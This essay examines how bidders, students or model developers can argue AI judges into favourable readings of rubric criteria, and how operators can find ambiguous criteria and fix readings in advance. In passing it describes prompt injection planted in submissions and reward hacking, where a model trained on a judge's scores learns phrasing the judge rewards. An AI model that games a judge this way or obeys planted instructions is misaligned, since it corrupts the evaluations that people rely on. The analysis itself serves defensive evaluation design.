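# Lobbying AI judges to reinterpret grading criteria

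## What an AI judge is and what it means to lobby one

An AI judge is a large language model that scores, ranks or decides on submissions, such as exam answers, bids for a contract or the output of another model. Most AI judges work from a rubric, which is a set of written criteria, each with a weight or a scale of marks. Criteria can often be read in more than one way, and a student, company or model developer with a stake in the result will prefer the reading that favours their side. Lobbying an AI judge means arguing to it for that reading.

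Lawyers have always argued for favorable readings of the rules before human judges, and few people think less of them for it. Lobbying an AI judge differs mainly in its setting. The argument arrives as text in the same prompt as the rubric, often with no colleague of the judge looking on. Anyone with a stake in the verdict can have another language model draft as many versions of the argument as they like.

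### What goes into the prompt

An AI judge has only its training and its prompt to guide it. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives a typical prompt in full. It first tells the judge to write feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric" and then give a whole number from 0 to 4. Slots for the original instruction, the answer and the rubric follow. Only headings separate the rubric from the answer, which comes from the party being judged.

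An AI judge can mark one submission at a time, which is called pointwise scoring, or pick the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a format in which the judge also receives a reference answer, which helps with factual questions on which the model alone may be unreliable. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences for training, while marking against a rubric and giving feedback to students require pointwise scores with a consistent meaning across cases. If lobbying persuades the judge to read a criterion generously, it raises a pointwise score directly, but it helps in a pairwise comparison only if the rival submission does not also benefit from that reading.

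The pairwise prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) leaves even more open. The judge receives a numbered list of criteria with the instruction to "weigh the ones that matter". It returns only A or B, so nobody can tell from its answer which criterion decided the choice.

Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score separate dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, is atomic, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that an impression of one quality is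 less likely to affect the verdict on another. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and adds a sentence or two of explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these explanations are rationalisations after the fact, which makes them weak evidence of how the judge understood the criterion.

### From verdicts to a score

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) the score for a submission judged on n criteria is

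score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not, and the w's are weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, gets to the same place by dividing by the total weight, and then averages over tasks. Autorubric also allows negative weights, which take marks off for specified faults.

Changing one verdict therefore moves the score by exactly that criterion's weight, regardless of how the submission did elsewhere or how close the call was. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticises ordinary practice for giving an uncertain verdict the same influence on the total as a highly confident one. An interested party so has most reason to argue about doubtful criteria, where a little persuasion can earn the full weight. Combining the scores differently does not look like the remedy,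 though the evidence comes from ordinary evaluation, not lobbying. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how the scores were combined. None of the variants helped consistently, and the design of the criteria mattered more.

AI judges also disagree with human graders when nobody is lobbying them. Rao and Callison-Burch used a dataset of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked on 27 yes-or-no criteria. On 819 held-out decisions, the model Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human mark 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% once the prompt included five marked examples. Since about one verdict in five differed from the human mark without any lobbying, a test of lobbying has to separate its effect from this existing disagreement.

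### Where the verdicts land

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, lists the main uses of AI judges within AI development: scoring benchmark answers, classifying content in live products and standing in for human raters when developers train new models. In training, the judge's score can serve directly as the reward, so how the judge interprets a criterion affects how the new model behaves. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) cites proposals to use language models as legal assistants and even as first-instance decision-makers.

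Public purchasing already offers examples of AI judges. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) describes US agencies with stretched staff and more proposals to review that are exploring AI help in choosing between bids. According to National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026), evaluators may use AI to summarise proposals, list strengths and weaknesses, check compliance and draft findings, and many solicitations do not disclose this. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) describes a solicitation in which an AI tool does the first review of proposals and the agency does not save the tool's report data. A losing bidder would have little chance of finding out how the tool interpreted the criteria. As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed the use of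 AI to evaluate proposals, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

The sums at stake can be large. TRAX International bid $420.0 million for a contract to support the Army's White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and lost to Southwest Range Services, which bid $449.4 million. TRAX sued, and Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports its allegation that an AI tool made up a weakness in its bid and that no evaluator checked the claim. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from losing bidders, had already rejected TRAX's protest. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) records that the Army conceded the weakness was a mistake, but GAO found that the award had not depended on it. The Army has declined to comment on the lawsuit, and AI's role remains an allegation.

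### One criterion, two readings

Suppose a tender gives 20 of its 100 points if "the safety claim is supported by independent testing". One bidder's tests come from a laboratory that is its own subsidiary. Everybody agrees on the facts. A narrow reading of "independent" requires separate ownership and gives the bidder none of the 20 points, while a wide reading requires only a separate team and gives it all of them. If the bidder has 65 points from the other criteria and its rival has 75 in total, the reading decides who wins the contract.

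The criterion is the written requirement, which is the same in both cases. A reading is one interpretation of the criterion that settles what counts as meeting it. An AI judge that returns "met" has both adopted a reading and applied it, usually without recording the reading. People often call this "applying the criteria", as if it were one step.

Both readings have counterparts in real law. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires third-party tests for children's products. The statute, as described in CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013), uses the narrow reading to define a third-party laboratory as one that the manufacturer does not own, manage or control. It makes an exception for a manufacturer's own laboratory if the Commission finds that it has protections against undue influence. The trade calls such a laboratory "firewalled",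 and CPSC has recognised several. Even the narrow definition needed further interpretation. In *Statement on the Commission's vote to approve a final rule* (2013), Commissioner Nord supported the regulation in general but called its test for whether a manufacturer "controlled" a laboratory "excessively stringent".

### Five things the bidder can do

In the tender, the bidder has noticed that its 20 points are at risk, and it can respond in several superficially similar ways.

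The bidder can supply a missing fact, for instance that it sold the laboratory to an outside investor last spring. The judge then applies the same reading of the criterion to a fuller record. The bidder can also write to the purchasing authority before the deadline to ask whether independent testing requires separate ownership. The people who wrote the criterion then choose the reading, and a fair authority will send its answer to every bidder.

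The bidder can argue for the wide reading. It accepts that it owns the laboratory but contends that using a separate team satisfies the requirement. If the argument works, the judge applies a different standard to the same facts.

It can also misstate a fact by describing the laboratory as an outside company. The defence is to check the ownership records. It can also plant instructions to the judge in the tender, which is known as prompt injection. The text is written to look like an order from the model's operator, in the hope that the model will obey it instead of assessing it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes rules against this in its judge prompts, added after preliminary experiments showed the problem. A rule against obeying orders in a submission does little against an argument about what "independent" means, because the argument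 contains no order.

Only arguing for the wide reading is lobbying, but actual disputes mix it with other kinds of argument. TRAX was correcting a fact when it objected that a weakness rested on something its proposal did not contain. It was arguing about a reading when it attacked the credit Southwest Range had received for "minimal and streamlined layers of management", a phrase from the Army's evaluation rather than the solicitation. TRAX wanted to measure layers by labour hours in the programme management office, where it had proposed fewer, but the Army meant the number of steps a decision must pass through. GAO sided with the Army after comparing the organisation charts, which showed that several of TRAX's departments reported through a deputy while Southwest Range's reported straight to the programme manager.

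### A sincere bidder who is right

Suppose the bidder honestly believes in the wide reading, and suppose the people who wrote the criterion did in fact mean a separate team. On the definition used here, its argument is still lobbying, because the bidder has a stake and argues for the reading that serves it. A cynical rival could send the judge exactly the same words, and the judge could not tell the honest bidder from the cynical one.

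A flip is a change of verdict after an argument or challenge, with the submission unchanged. A flip from "unmet" to "met" is corrective if whoever wrote the criterion meant a separate team, and corrupting if they meant separate ownership. The sincere bidder has done nothing blameworthy, and a judge that ignored all argument would have got this bidder's case wrong. It is still simpler to call the bidder's argument lobbying and let the word imply no blame. If "lobbying" covered only arguments for wrong readings, nobody could say whether an argument was lobbying until they had settled the correct reading, which is what the dispute is about.

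Courts have dealt with a similar case. In the UK Supreme Court's *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014), a losing bidder relied on witnesses who had not understood the criteria as the winner had. The court held that criteria must allow all reasonably well-informed and normally diligent bidders to interpret them in the same way, and that the court decides for itself whether they do, so the witnesses' actual understanding did not settle the question. CMS's *Is the cheapest tender the most economically advantageous?* explains that the European ruling behind this test also requires the contracting authority to keep to one interpretation. Still, the first-instance judge in the UK case thought it unrealistic to demand criteria so detailed that two reasonable people could never differ over them. That seems right, and it means that if a criterion was written without considering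 subsidiaries, there may be no correct reading to measure an AI judge's flip against until somebody with authority picks one.

The line between fact and argument is even less clear. "Our test team has its own director" is a fact, but it helps the bidder only on the wide reading, so offering it pushes the judge toward that reading. A published answer from the authority that a separate team suffices is also a fact, and it settles which reading is correct. A workable rule is to treat a statement as information if it would matter on either reading or if it records what the criteria's authors decided. If its only use is to make one reading more attractive, it counts as lobbying, even if it looks innocent.

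### Four points of entry

The argument can be part of the submission, as a paragraph in the tender arguing that the subsidiary's tests count as independent. The judge has to read the tender, so it reads the argument too.

Lobbying can come in a separate brief before the verdict, as in a court. Suttle and Lillis tested this with 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Language models acting as advocates wrote arguments of varying quality for both sides, and the experiment measured how closely the AI judge's decision followed the better advocate. This measures persuasion on whole legal questions and does not isolate a change in how the judge read any one criterion.

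Students who dispute a mark and companies that protest an award commonly challenge the verdict after it is given. The Meta researchers recorded the first verdicts of nine AI judges and then challenged them, either once or over ten turns. The challenges ranged from mild doubt to arguments that another model tailored to the conversation. The researchers counted every change of verdict. A judge may change its verdict because it reads the criteria differently, sees the facts differently or simply gives way under pressure, and the count does not separate these causes.

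The last route is through training, and it requires no advocate. When a model is trained on a judge's scores, phrasing that the judge scores highly earns reward and becomes more common in the model's answers. This is one form of reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. A model trained this way to draft tenders could learn to describe every in-house laboratory in terms its judge accepts as meaning "independent", even though no person had written that argument.

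## Finding the places where criteria can be read in more than one way

A bidder whose tests came from its own subsidiary has an incentive to notice that "independent" can mean two things. The purchasing authority lacks that incentive and may learn of the ambiguity only when someone argues about it. To find such ambiguities first, an operator has to read the rubric as an interested party would, before any submissions arrive.

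### How to search a rubric

Researchers have tried most of the parts of such a search separately. Put together, they make a procedure that a small team can follow.

1. Start with the criteria that carry the most weight. For each, write down the reading that each interested party would prefer. If everybody would prefer the same reading, move on.
2. Invent a submission that passes on one reading and fails on another. For the tender, this is a bid whose tests come from a subsidiary with a separate team.
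3. Invent some controls, meaning submissions that clearly pass or clearly fail on any sensible reading. A bid tested by a national laboratory would do, and so would a bid with no tests at all.
4. Give all of these to AI judges built on different models and to a few people who know the subject. Reword the criterion in some of the runs, and do not mention the competing readings.
5. Where criteria pull in opposite directions, calculate whether the winner changes across the weights that the rubric allows.
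6. Take the results to whoever wrote the rubric and ask which reading they meant.

If the verdicts split on the invented submissions but agree on the controls, the criterion can be read in more than one way. If they split on the controls too, the judges are probably at fault. Agreement on everything is harder to interpret, because the criterion may be clear or the judges may all share a reading that its authors never intended. For the most heavily weighted criteria, it makes sense to ask the authors what they meant even when the verdicts agree. Their answers can also be used to write a locked rubric, which fixes the readings before anyone submits.

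### Four sources of doubt

The search can turn up four different problems, and they need different repairs.

An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Independent" in the tender is ambiguous in the same way, and defining it removes the ambiguity.

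A term can still have a vague boundary after it has been defined. "Tall" has one meaning, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Suppose the authority rules that a laboratory is independent if the bidder does not control it. If the bidder owns 30% of the laboratory and appoints two of its seven directors, it is still hard to say whether the laboratory is independent. A numerical threshold or a few decided examples will help more here than another definition.

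A rubric can be ambiguous even when each criterion is clear by itself, because it may have no trade-off rule for how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

A criterion can also be unclear because nobody foresaw the case at hand. For example, the laboratory may have belonged to somebody else when it ran the tests, and the bidder may have bought it a month before the deadline. If the people who wrote the criterion never considered when the laboratory had to be independent, rereading the word "independent" won't settle the question, and somebody has to decide it now.

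Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly treat ambiguity and vagueness together, because a single term often has both. The difference matters somewhat in practice for lobbying. If an advocate wins an argument about an ambiguous word, the judge adopts a new definition that should then apply to every submission. Winning an argument about a vague boundary changes the result for only one case, which is harder for others to notice.

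### A trade-off in numbers

Take two responses that a judge has scored from 0 to 1 on accuracy and brevity. Response 1 gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity. Response 2 gets 0.6 and 0.9. Nobody disputes these scores. If accuracy carries the weight w and brevity carries the rest, the totals are

response 1: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

response 2: 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.3w

and response 1 leads by 0.8w − 0.5. This difference changes sign at w = 0.625. Response 1 wins with any higher weight on accuracy, and response 2 wins with any lower one.

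Suppose the rubric's only guidance is "accuracy matters most". With two criteria, this requires only that w be above 0.5. Response 2 wins by 0.06 if w is 0.55, and response 1 wins by 0.06 if w is 0.7, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. An advocate for response 2 can accept every score, agree that accuracy matters most, and argue only that brevity deserves 45% of the marks.

A range of weights is enough to repair the criterion here. "Accuracy counts for at least two-thirds" allows many weights, but response 1 wins with all of them. The weight at which the winner changes will be different for another pair of responses, though, so a range that decides this comparison may not decide that one.

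Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turn this into a general test. They compute the smallest and largest difference between two responses over all the weightings that the rubric permits. The rubric supports a winner if both have the same sign, but not if the range includes zero. In the example, the difference runs from just above −0.1 to 0.3, so the rubric does not support a winner. When a rubric requires only that every weight be positive, a response wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance.

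### Judges that supply the missing rule

When the criteria don't settle which answer wins, a judge can report the gap or name a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that needs an extra premise about trade-offs that the judge does not declare. The term describes only the judge's output, not what happens inside the model.

TradeoffBench is a test built from simple tasks with five yes-or-no criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. In its cleanest version, the judges received the correct result on every criterion instead of the responses themselves, along with the Pareto rule and an explicit ban on weights, priorities and majority voting. When the criteria conflicted, with each response better on at least one, the only right answer was "underdetermined". Six open-weight models, run without extended reasoning, got every control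 right but still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model.

The researchers then swapped the order of the two responses to see which choices did not depend on which response was shown first. In 577 instances, a model chose the same response after the swap. Each time, it was the response that won more criteria, although the prompt had banned this majority rule.

Extended reasoning almost removed the fault, with three models breaking the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But that test supplied both the scores and the rule, and real rubrics often include neither. When GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, read the responses itself and had no trade-off rule, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of a known conflict. In 119 of those cases, or 29.8% of the 400, it stated no premise that would justify the choice. When the prompt included the explicit rule, it named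 no winner in any of the 400. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole improvement.

Even a clear trade-off rule leaves the individual criteria open to interpretation. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol applied the Pareto rule to its own scores without error but still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid runs, because it had scored the criteria differently from the raters and found no conflict. An interested party who cannot dispute the weights could still dispute how each criterion is scored.

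These experiments show how often a verdict depends on an unwritten premise, but because none of them included an advocate, they don't show how easily an argument could replace that premise with another. I would guess that an unwritten premise is easier to replace than a written one.

 

As a remedy, Pan and colleagues propose using ordinary software to determine whether the rubric supports a winner, and requiring anyone who wants more verdicts to state the premise they add. They tested this on 30,425 comparisons that people had judged on four criteria. Adding the premise that every weight lies between 20% and 40% raised the share of decided comparisons from 78.0% to 80.5%. The added verdicts disagreed with the human's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for those that Pareto dominance had already settled.

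### One reading, unannounced

An ambiguous word may leave no trace in the verdict, unlike missing weights, which show up in the arithmetic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe "ambiguity collapse", in which a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would ordinarily work out the meaning.

Their example from AI judging is OpenAI's proposed framework for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. A judge model grades answers against a detailed rubric, flags faults such as asymmetric coverage or personal political expression, and assigns a bias score. The rubric relies on terms such as "objectivity", "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage". Political traditions differ over what every one of these means, and the bias score does not show which interpretation the judge used. Defining the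 terms would reduce the ambiguity, but an answer with slightly lopsided coverage would still be a borderline case.

The dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* was over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount, the model gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Neither answer described the competing meanings on which the case depended.

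This argument is conceptual, with illustrations, and does not measure how often collapse does harm. An obvious objection is that human graders settle on readings all the time, and an exam board has to give a mark even when the meaning of "appropriate" is debatable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose. They think models deserve separate treatment because one model applies its choice to enormous numbers of cases, users tend to take its output as final, and there is usually no procedure for contesting it. For an AI judge, the lack of a procedure seems the most serious of these problems, and the operator can change it. A first step is to decide which reading the judge should use and write it down.

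### An exam answer the regulation did not provide for

A study of the Thai bar exam suggests that agreement among AI judges does not show that a criterion is clear. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers, using the same question, model answer and official grading regulation.

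The regulation grades an answer on whether its conclusion is right and how good its reasoning is. A right conclusion earns 0 to 1 marks out of 10 with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. On a question about the authority of company directors, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the exception for people acting in good faith, which the model answer treats as decisive. The regulation has no rule on whether such an omission makes the reasoning unusable or merely imperfect.

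The examiners gave one of these answers 1, 7 and 8, though they agreed that the conclusion was right and the citation was missing. The three AI judges that the researchers studied most closely gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and each named the missing section in its explanation. The marks differed because the markers read the regulation differently. Nobody was lobbying, but this is one of the few studies to isolate a difference in reading.

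On the three contested answers, 22 of the 26 models averaged within one mark of the 6-to-8 range that the two lenient examiners used. Three averaged between the lenient and strict readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano averaged close to the strict examiner, at 2.33, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5, so no model reproduced the strict reading consistently.

An operator who had consulted only the models would have seen little sign of disagreement. The three closely studied models scored 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the examiners scored 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Without the three contested answers, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the common practice of choosing an AI judge by its agreement with a human panel makes this blind spot worse, because a model that shared the minority's reading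 would score lower and be less likely to be chosen.

The sample is very small, with three contested answers to one question and only one examiner in the minority. That examiner was also slightly stricter on the other 12 answers, averaging 5.5 against the colleagues' 6.3 and 6.1, but that difference is much smaller than the gap between 1 and 8. The study is enough to justify including people in the search, particularly people known to disagree with one another.

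### Measuring how open a criterion is

A search across a long rubric needs some way to rank criteria. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure the spread of verdicts with entropy,

D = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of judges that return each verdict. With yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

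Five open-weight models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share of conversations with a dissent was above 85%. One dissenter in five is a low threshold for disagreement, but developers have used rules of this kind to train models.

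He and colleagues then borrowed two remedies from law. Courts follow canons of interpretation, so the researchers told all the judges to use the same approach, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though the benefit depended on the rule and the approach. Legislatures and agencies amend unclear rules, so the researchers also had a model rewrite five rules until twelve simulated interpreters, all the same model with different instructions, agreed more often.

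Rewriting one rule reduced average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. The original required responses to "minimize overall threats to humanity", while the revision asks them to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The new wording doesn't seem much clearer to a human reader, so the process may have found words that this particular model happens to interpret in only one way.

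Another revision replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery with a ban on promoting or condoning them. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, but a neutral history of the slave trade could fail the original rule and pass the revised one. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that better consistency does not guarantee that a rule keeps its intended meaning. An operator who rewrites a criterion this way may settle the dispute in one party's favour without noticing.

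Entropy also depends on the cases the judges see. A random sample of bids might contain no subsidiaries, which would make "independent" look clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building difficult cases on purpose. Its method, DELTA, starts from several alternative versions of a policy. A language model takes two versions at a time and invents cases that comply with one and, where possible, violate the other. The invented submission in step 2 of the search uses the same idea.

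Raters with different viewpoints then answer two questions about each policy and case, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Asking both catches the situation in which a policy simply does not address the case. The two answers combine into a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the rater cannot tell. If m is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

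d = 4m(1 − m)

and the policy's score is the average of d over the cases. When every rater says "permitted", d is 0. With eight out of ten it is 0.64, and with an even split it is 1. It is also 1 if every rater answers 0.5, so the measure counts a rule that nobody can apply as well as one that people apply in opposite ways.

Dong and colleagues compared scores from simulated raters with scores from real people, 30 for each of 20 university policies on free speech. The rank correlation was 0.48, which is high enough to help decide where to look first but too low to certify a criterion as clear. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was did much worse. To expose this weakness, the researchers built a set of policies whose decisive-sounding language concealed real disagreement. The direct ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse of the DELTA order, which shows that direct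 ratings can fail badly but not how often they do. Direct questions may work better with a checklist made for one field. For example, Dong and colleagues cite work in which a model's clarity scores helped predict which prediction-market contracts people later disputed.

Rewording the criterion, as step 4 suggests, has a precedent in content moderation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case and sends the case to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. But a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the policy.

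In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 138 questions about how ordinary speakers would understand insurance terms, such as "accessory" in a car policy. They worded each question nine ways. A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question. The researchers note that someone with a stake in the outcome could keep trying prompts until one gave the answer they wanted.

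That headline number needs care because the models included GPT-2 and several that had no training in following instructions, and some wordings contained double negatives that people find confusing too. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same answer under at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 questions. All of these models are now old, so the figures are not reliable estimates for current judges. They do show that the search needs controls, because an unstable judge can otherwise make every criterion look ambiguous.

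### Whether judges use the "undetermined" verdict

An operator could skip much of this by giving the judge a third option, like "cannot assess" in Autorubric, and checking where the judge uses it, but only if judges choose that option when they should.

The best evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges claims with evidence attached and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. A panel of three models chose "supported" or "refuted" for 18.7% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. Four newer models, judging individually with reasoning off or set to the minimum, did so for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims.

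One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so under a rule that sent only low-confidence verdicts to a person, nobody would have reviewed this one.

These rates came from a prompt that listed the conditions for "conflicting", told the judges not to reduce such cases to a direction, and gave three worked examples. When Xu replaced it with a neutral prompt that only named the four options, the newer models chose a direction on about 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Simply adding "undetermined" to the list of permitted answers will therefore miss many cases.

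When Xu asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided, they often recognised the conflict. The two models whose answers met the study's validity checks identified it in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had earlier chosen a direction. Asking about the conflict separately from the verdict may therefore help. However, a version of this that Xu tested recovered only about half of the missed cases and, in the strongest judge, did so mostly by labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

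Mixed evidence is a different problem from an ambiguous criterion, because a judge may apply the right definition of "supported" and still mishandle evidence that points both ways. The labels are also the dataset's own, and Xu did not complete an independent check of them. Even so, the result fits what happened on TradeoffBench, where GPT-6.1-sol declined to name a winner every time it had an explicit rule for doing so, but named one in 44% of conflicts when it had no such rule. Judges seem to need a definite condition for returning "undetermined", and operators can't write that condition until they know where the criteria can be read in more than one way. They can then reuse the invented submissions from the search to test whether the judge returns "undetermined" on cases where they know it should.

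## Fixing the reading before any submission is seen

Once the purchasing authority knows that "independent" can mean separate ownership or just a separate team, it can choose a reading immediately or wait for the bids. Real bids may help it see which reading works better, but once they are in, anyone who argues for a reading can also see who wins under it.

A bidder can expect more points if it chooses the reading after learning which one it satisfies. Suppose that, months before the deadline, it has a 50% chance of selling its laboratory in time and an independent 60% chance of giving the laboratory its own team. If the authority fixes the ownership reading now, the bidder can expect 10 of the 20 points. Under the team reading, it can expect 12. If the reading stays open and the bidder can talk the judge into whichever one suits it, it loses the points only when both plans fail. The probability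 of that is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the bidder can expect 16 points. With five independent readings that each offer an even chance, a bidder that chooses afterwards gets the points 97% of the time.

No real bidder wins every argument, so these figures are upper limits. How much a judge's standards shift in practice has to be measured, and the best-known experiment on this used human judges.

### Choosing criteria after meeting the candidates

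*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies in which people assigned male and female applicants to gender-stereotypical jobs, such as police chief. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match the credentials of the applicant of the favoured gender, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths and weaknesses. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

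This isolates a change in the standard, because neither the applicants' files nor people's impressions of them changed. Strictly, people changed how much importance they gave each criterion, which is closer to a missing trade-off rule than to an ambiguous word.

The original samples were small, and the basic effect has not replicated. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined materials from the first of the 2005 studies and a 2007 follow-up in a much larger replication. Male evaluators slightly favoured the women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed no consistent preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift the criteria, but in favour of the women, the reverse of the original result. Of the 194 researchers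 who made forecasts, 184 had expected the male evaluators to discriminate against women.

Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed what the study was about. Either way, the replication did not rerun the commitment experiment, which is the part that matters for AI judges.

Better evidence for commitment comes from a large experiment by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants evaluated two studies on whether home care or day care is better for children. One study used random assignment, the other used statistical matching, and they reached different conclusions. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned the results. The others rejected the method whose result contradicted their beliefs. This bias disappeared among those who had committed in advance, as Ebersole had predicted in a registered plan.

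The bias followed what people already believed. An earlier study had found that parents' hopes mattered more than their beliefs, but the reanalysis did not reproduce that result. So there is fair evidence that committing first stops people from bending a standard towards the answer they expect, but much weaker evidence that it does so for the answer they want. Neither experiment included an advocate or an AI judge.

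### An advocate who has seen the evidence

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents an economic model of an advocate who cannot change the evidence but can offer an account of what it means. The account specifies how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. The person being persuaded adopts whichever account better explains the evidence they have seen, given their prior beliefs.

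Suppose a judge has to decide whether a product is safe and initially gives it a 50% chance. The laboratory's report can be clean or mixed, and the judge correctly believes that safe products get mixed reports 40% of the time and unsafe ones 80% of the time. The report comes back mixed. The bidder then claims that safe products get mixed reports 90% of the time, because careful testing nearly always turns up small anomalies, and that unsafe ones get them 40% of the time, because their makers tend to hide anomalies.

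| Account | Chance of a mixed report | Product safe, given a mixed report | Chance of a clean report | Product safe, given a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own | 60% | 33% | 40% | 75% |
| Bidder's | 65% | 69% | 35% | 14% |

The mixed report has a 65% chance under the bidder's account and only 60% under the judge's own, so the judge switches to the bidder's account and becomes 69% confident in the product, up from 33%. If the points require 60% confidence, the bidder gets them. If the report had come back clean, the judge would have kept its own account, which explains a clean report better, and would have been 75% confident, so the bidder gets the points either way.

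If the judge has to settle on one account before the report arrives, no single account can raise its confidence above 50% after both results, because its confidence after the two results must average out to the starting point. If the bidder chooses the account, it gets the points only after a mixed report, which happens 60% of the time. If a disinterested authority chooses the correct account, the bidder gets the points only after a clean report, which happens 40% of the time. The bidder's chance of getting the points falls with each step away from a free choice after the fact.

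The judge itself has to commit to one account before it sees the report. Requiring only the bidder to submit its account early would achieve nothing, because a judge that waits for the report before choosing between the accounts would pass the bidder whatever the result. For the same reason, an advocate who may file several accounts in advance, one for each possible result, gives up very little.

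There is a limit to what the advocate can do afterwards. By Bayes' rule,

P(safe | report) = P(safe) × P(report | safe) / P(report)

and since P(report | safe) cannot exceed 1, the judge's confidence cannot exceed P(safe) / P(report). An account that beats the judge's own must make P(report) at least 0.6, so the limit is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. Accounts that fit better persuade less. On an account where every product gets a mixed report the fit is perfect, but the report then says nothing and the judge stays at 50%.

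The limit would have disappeared if the judge's own account had given the mixed report a chance of 50% or less. Schwartzstein and Sunderam similarly conclude that even someone who has heard the true account can be badly misled when it fits the evidence poorly. Interpreting the criteria after seeing a submission is therefore most dangerous when the submission is surprising.

The model concerns the meaning of evidence. For a criterion, the closest counterpart to fit is how naturally a reading suits the wording, and the model does not cover how much weight an AI judge gives to that. It is safer to apply the point about timing to criteria, since it requires only an advocate who knows the result and a judge that has not yet decided.

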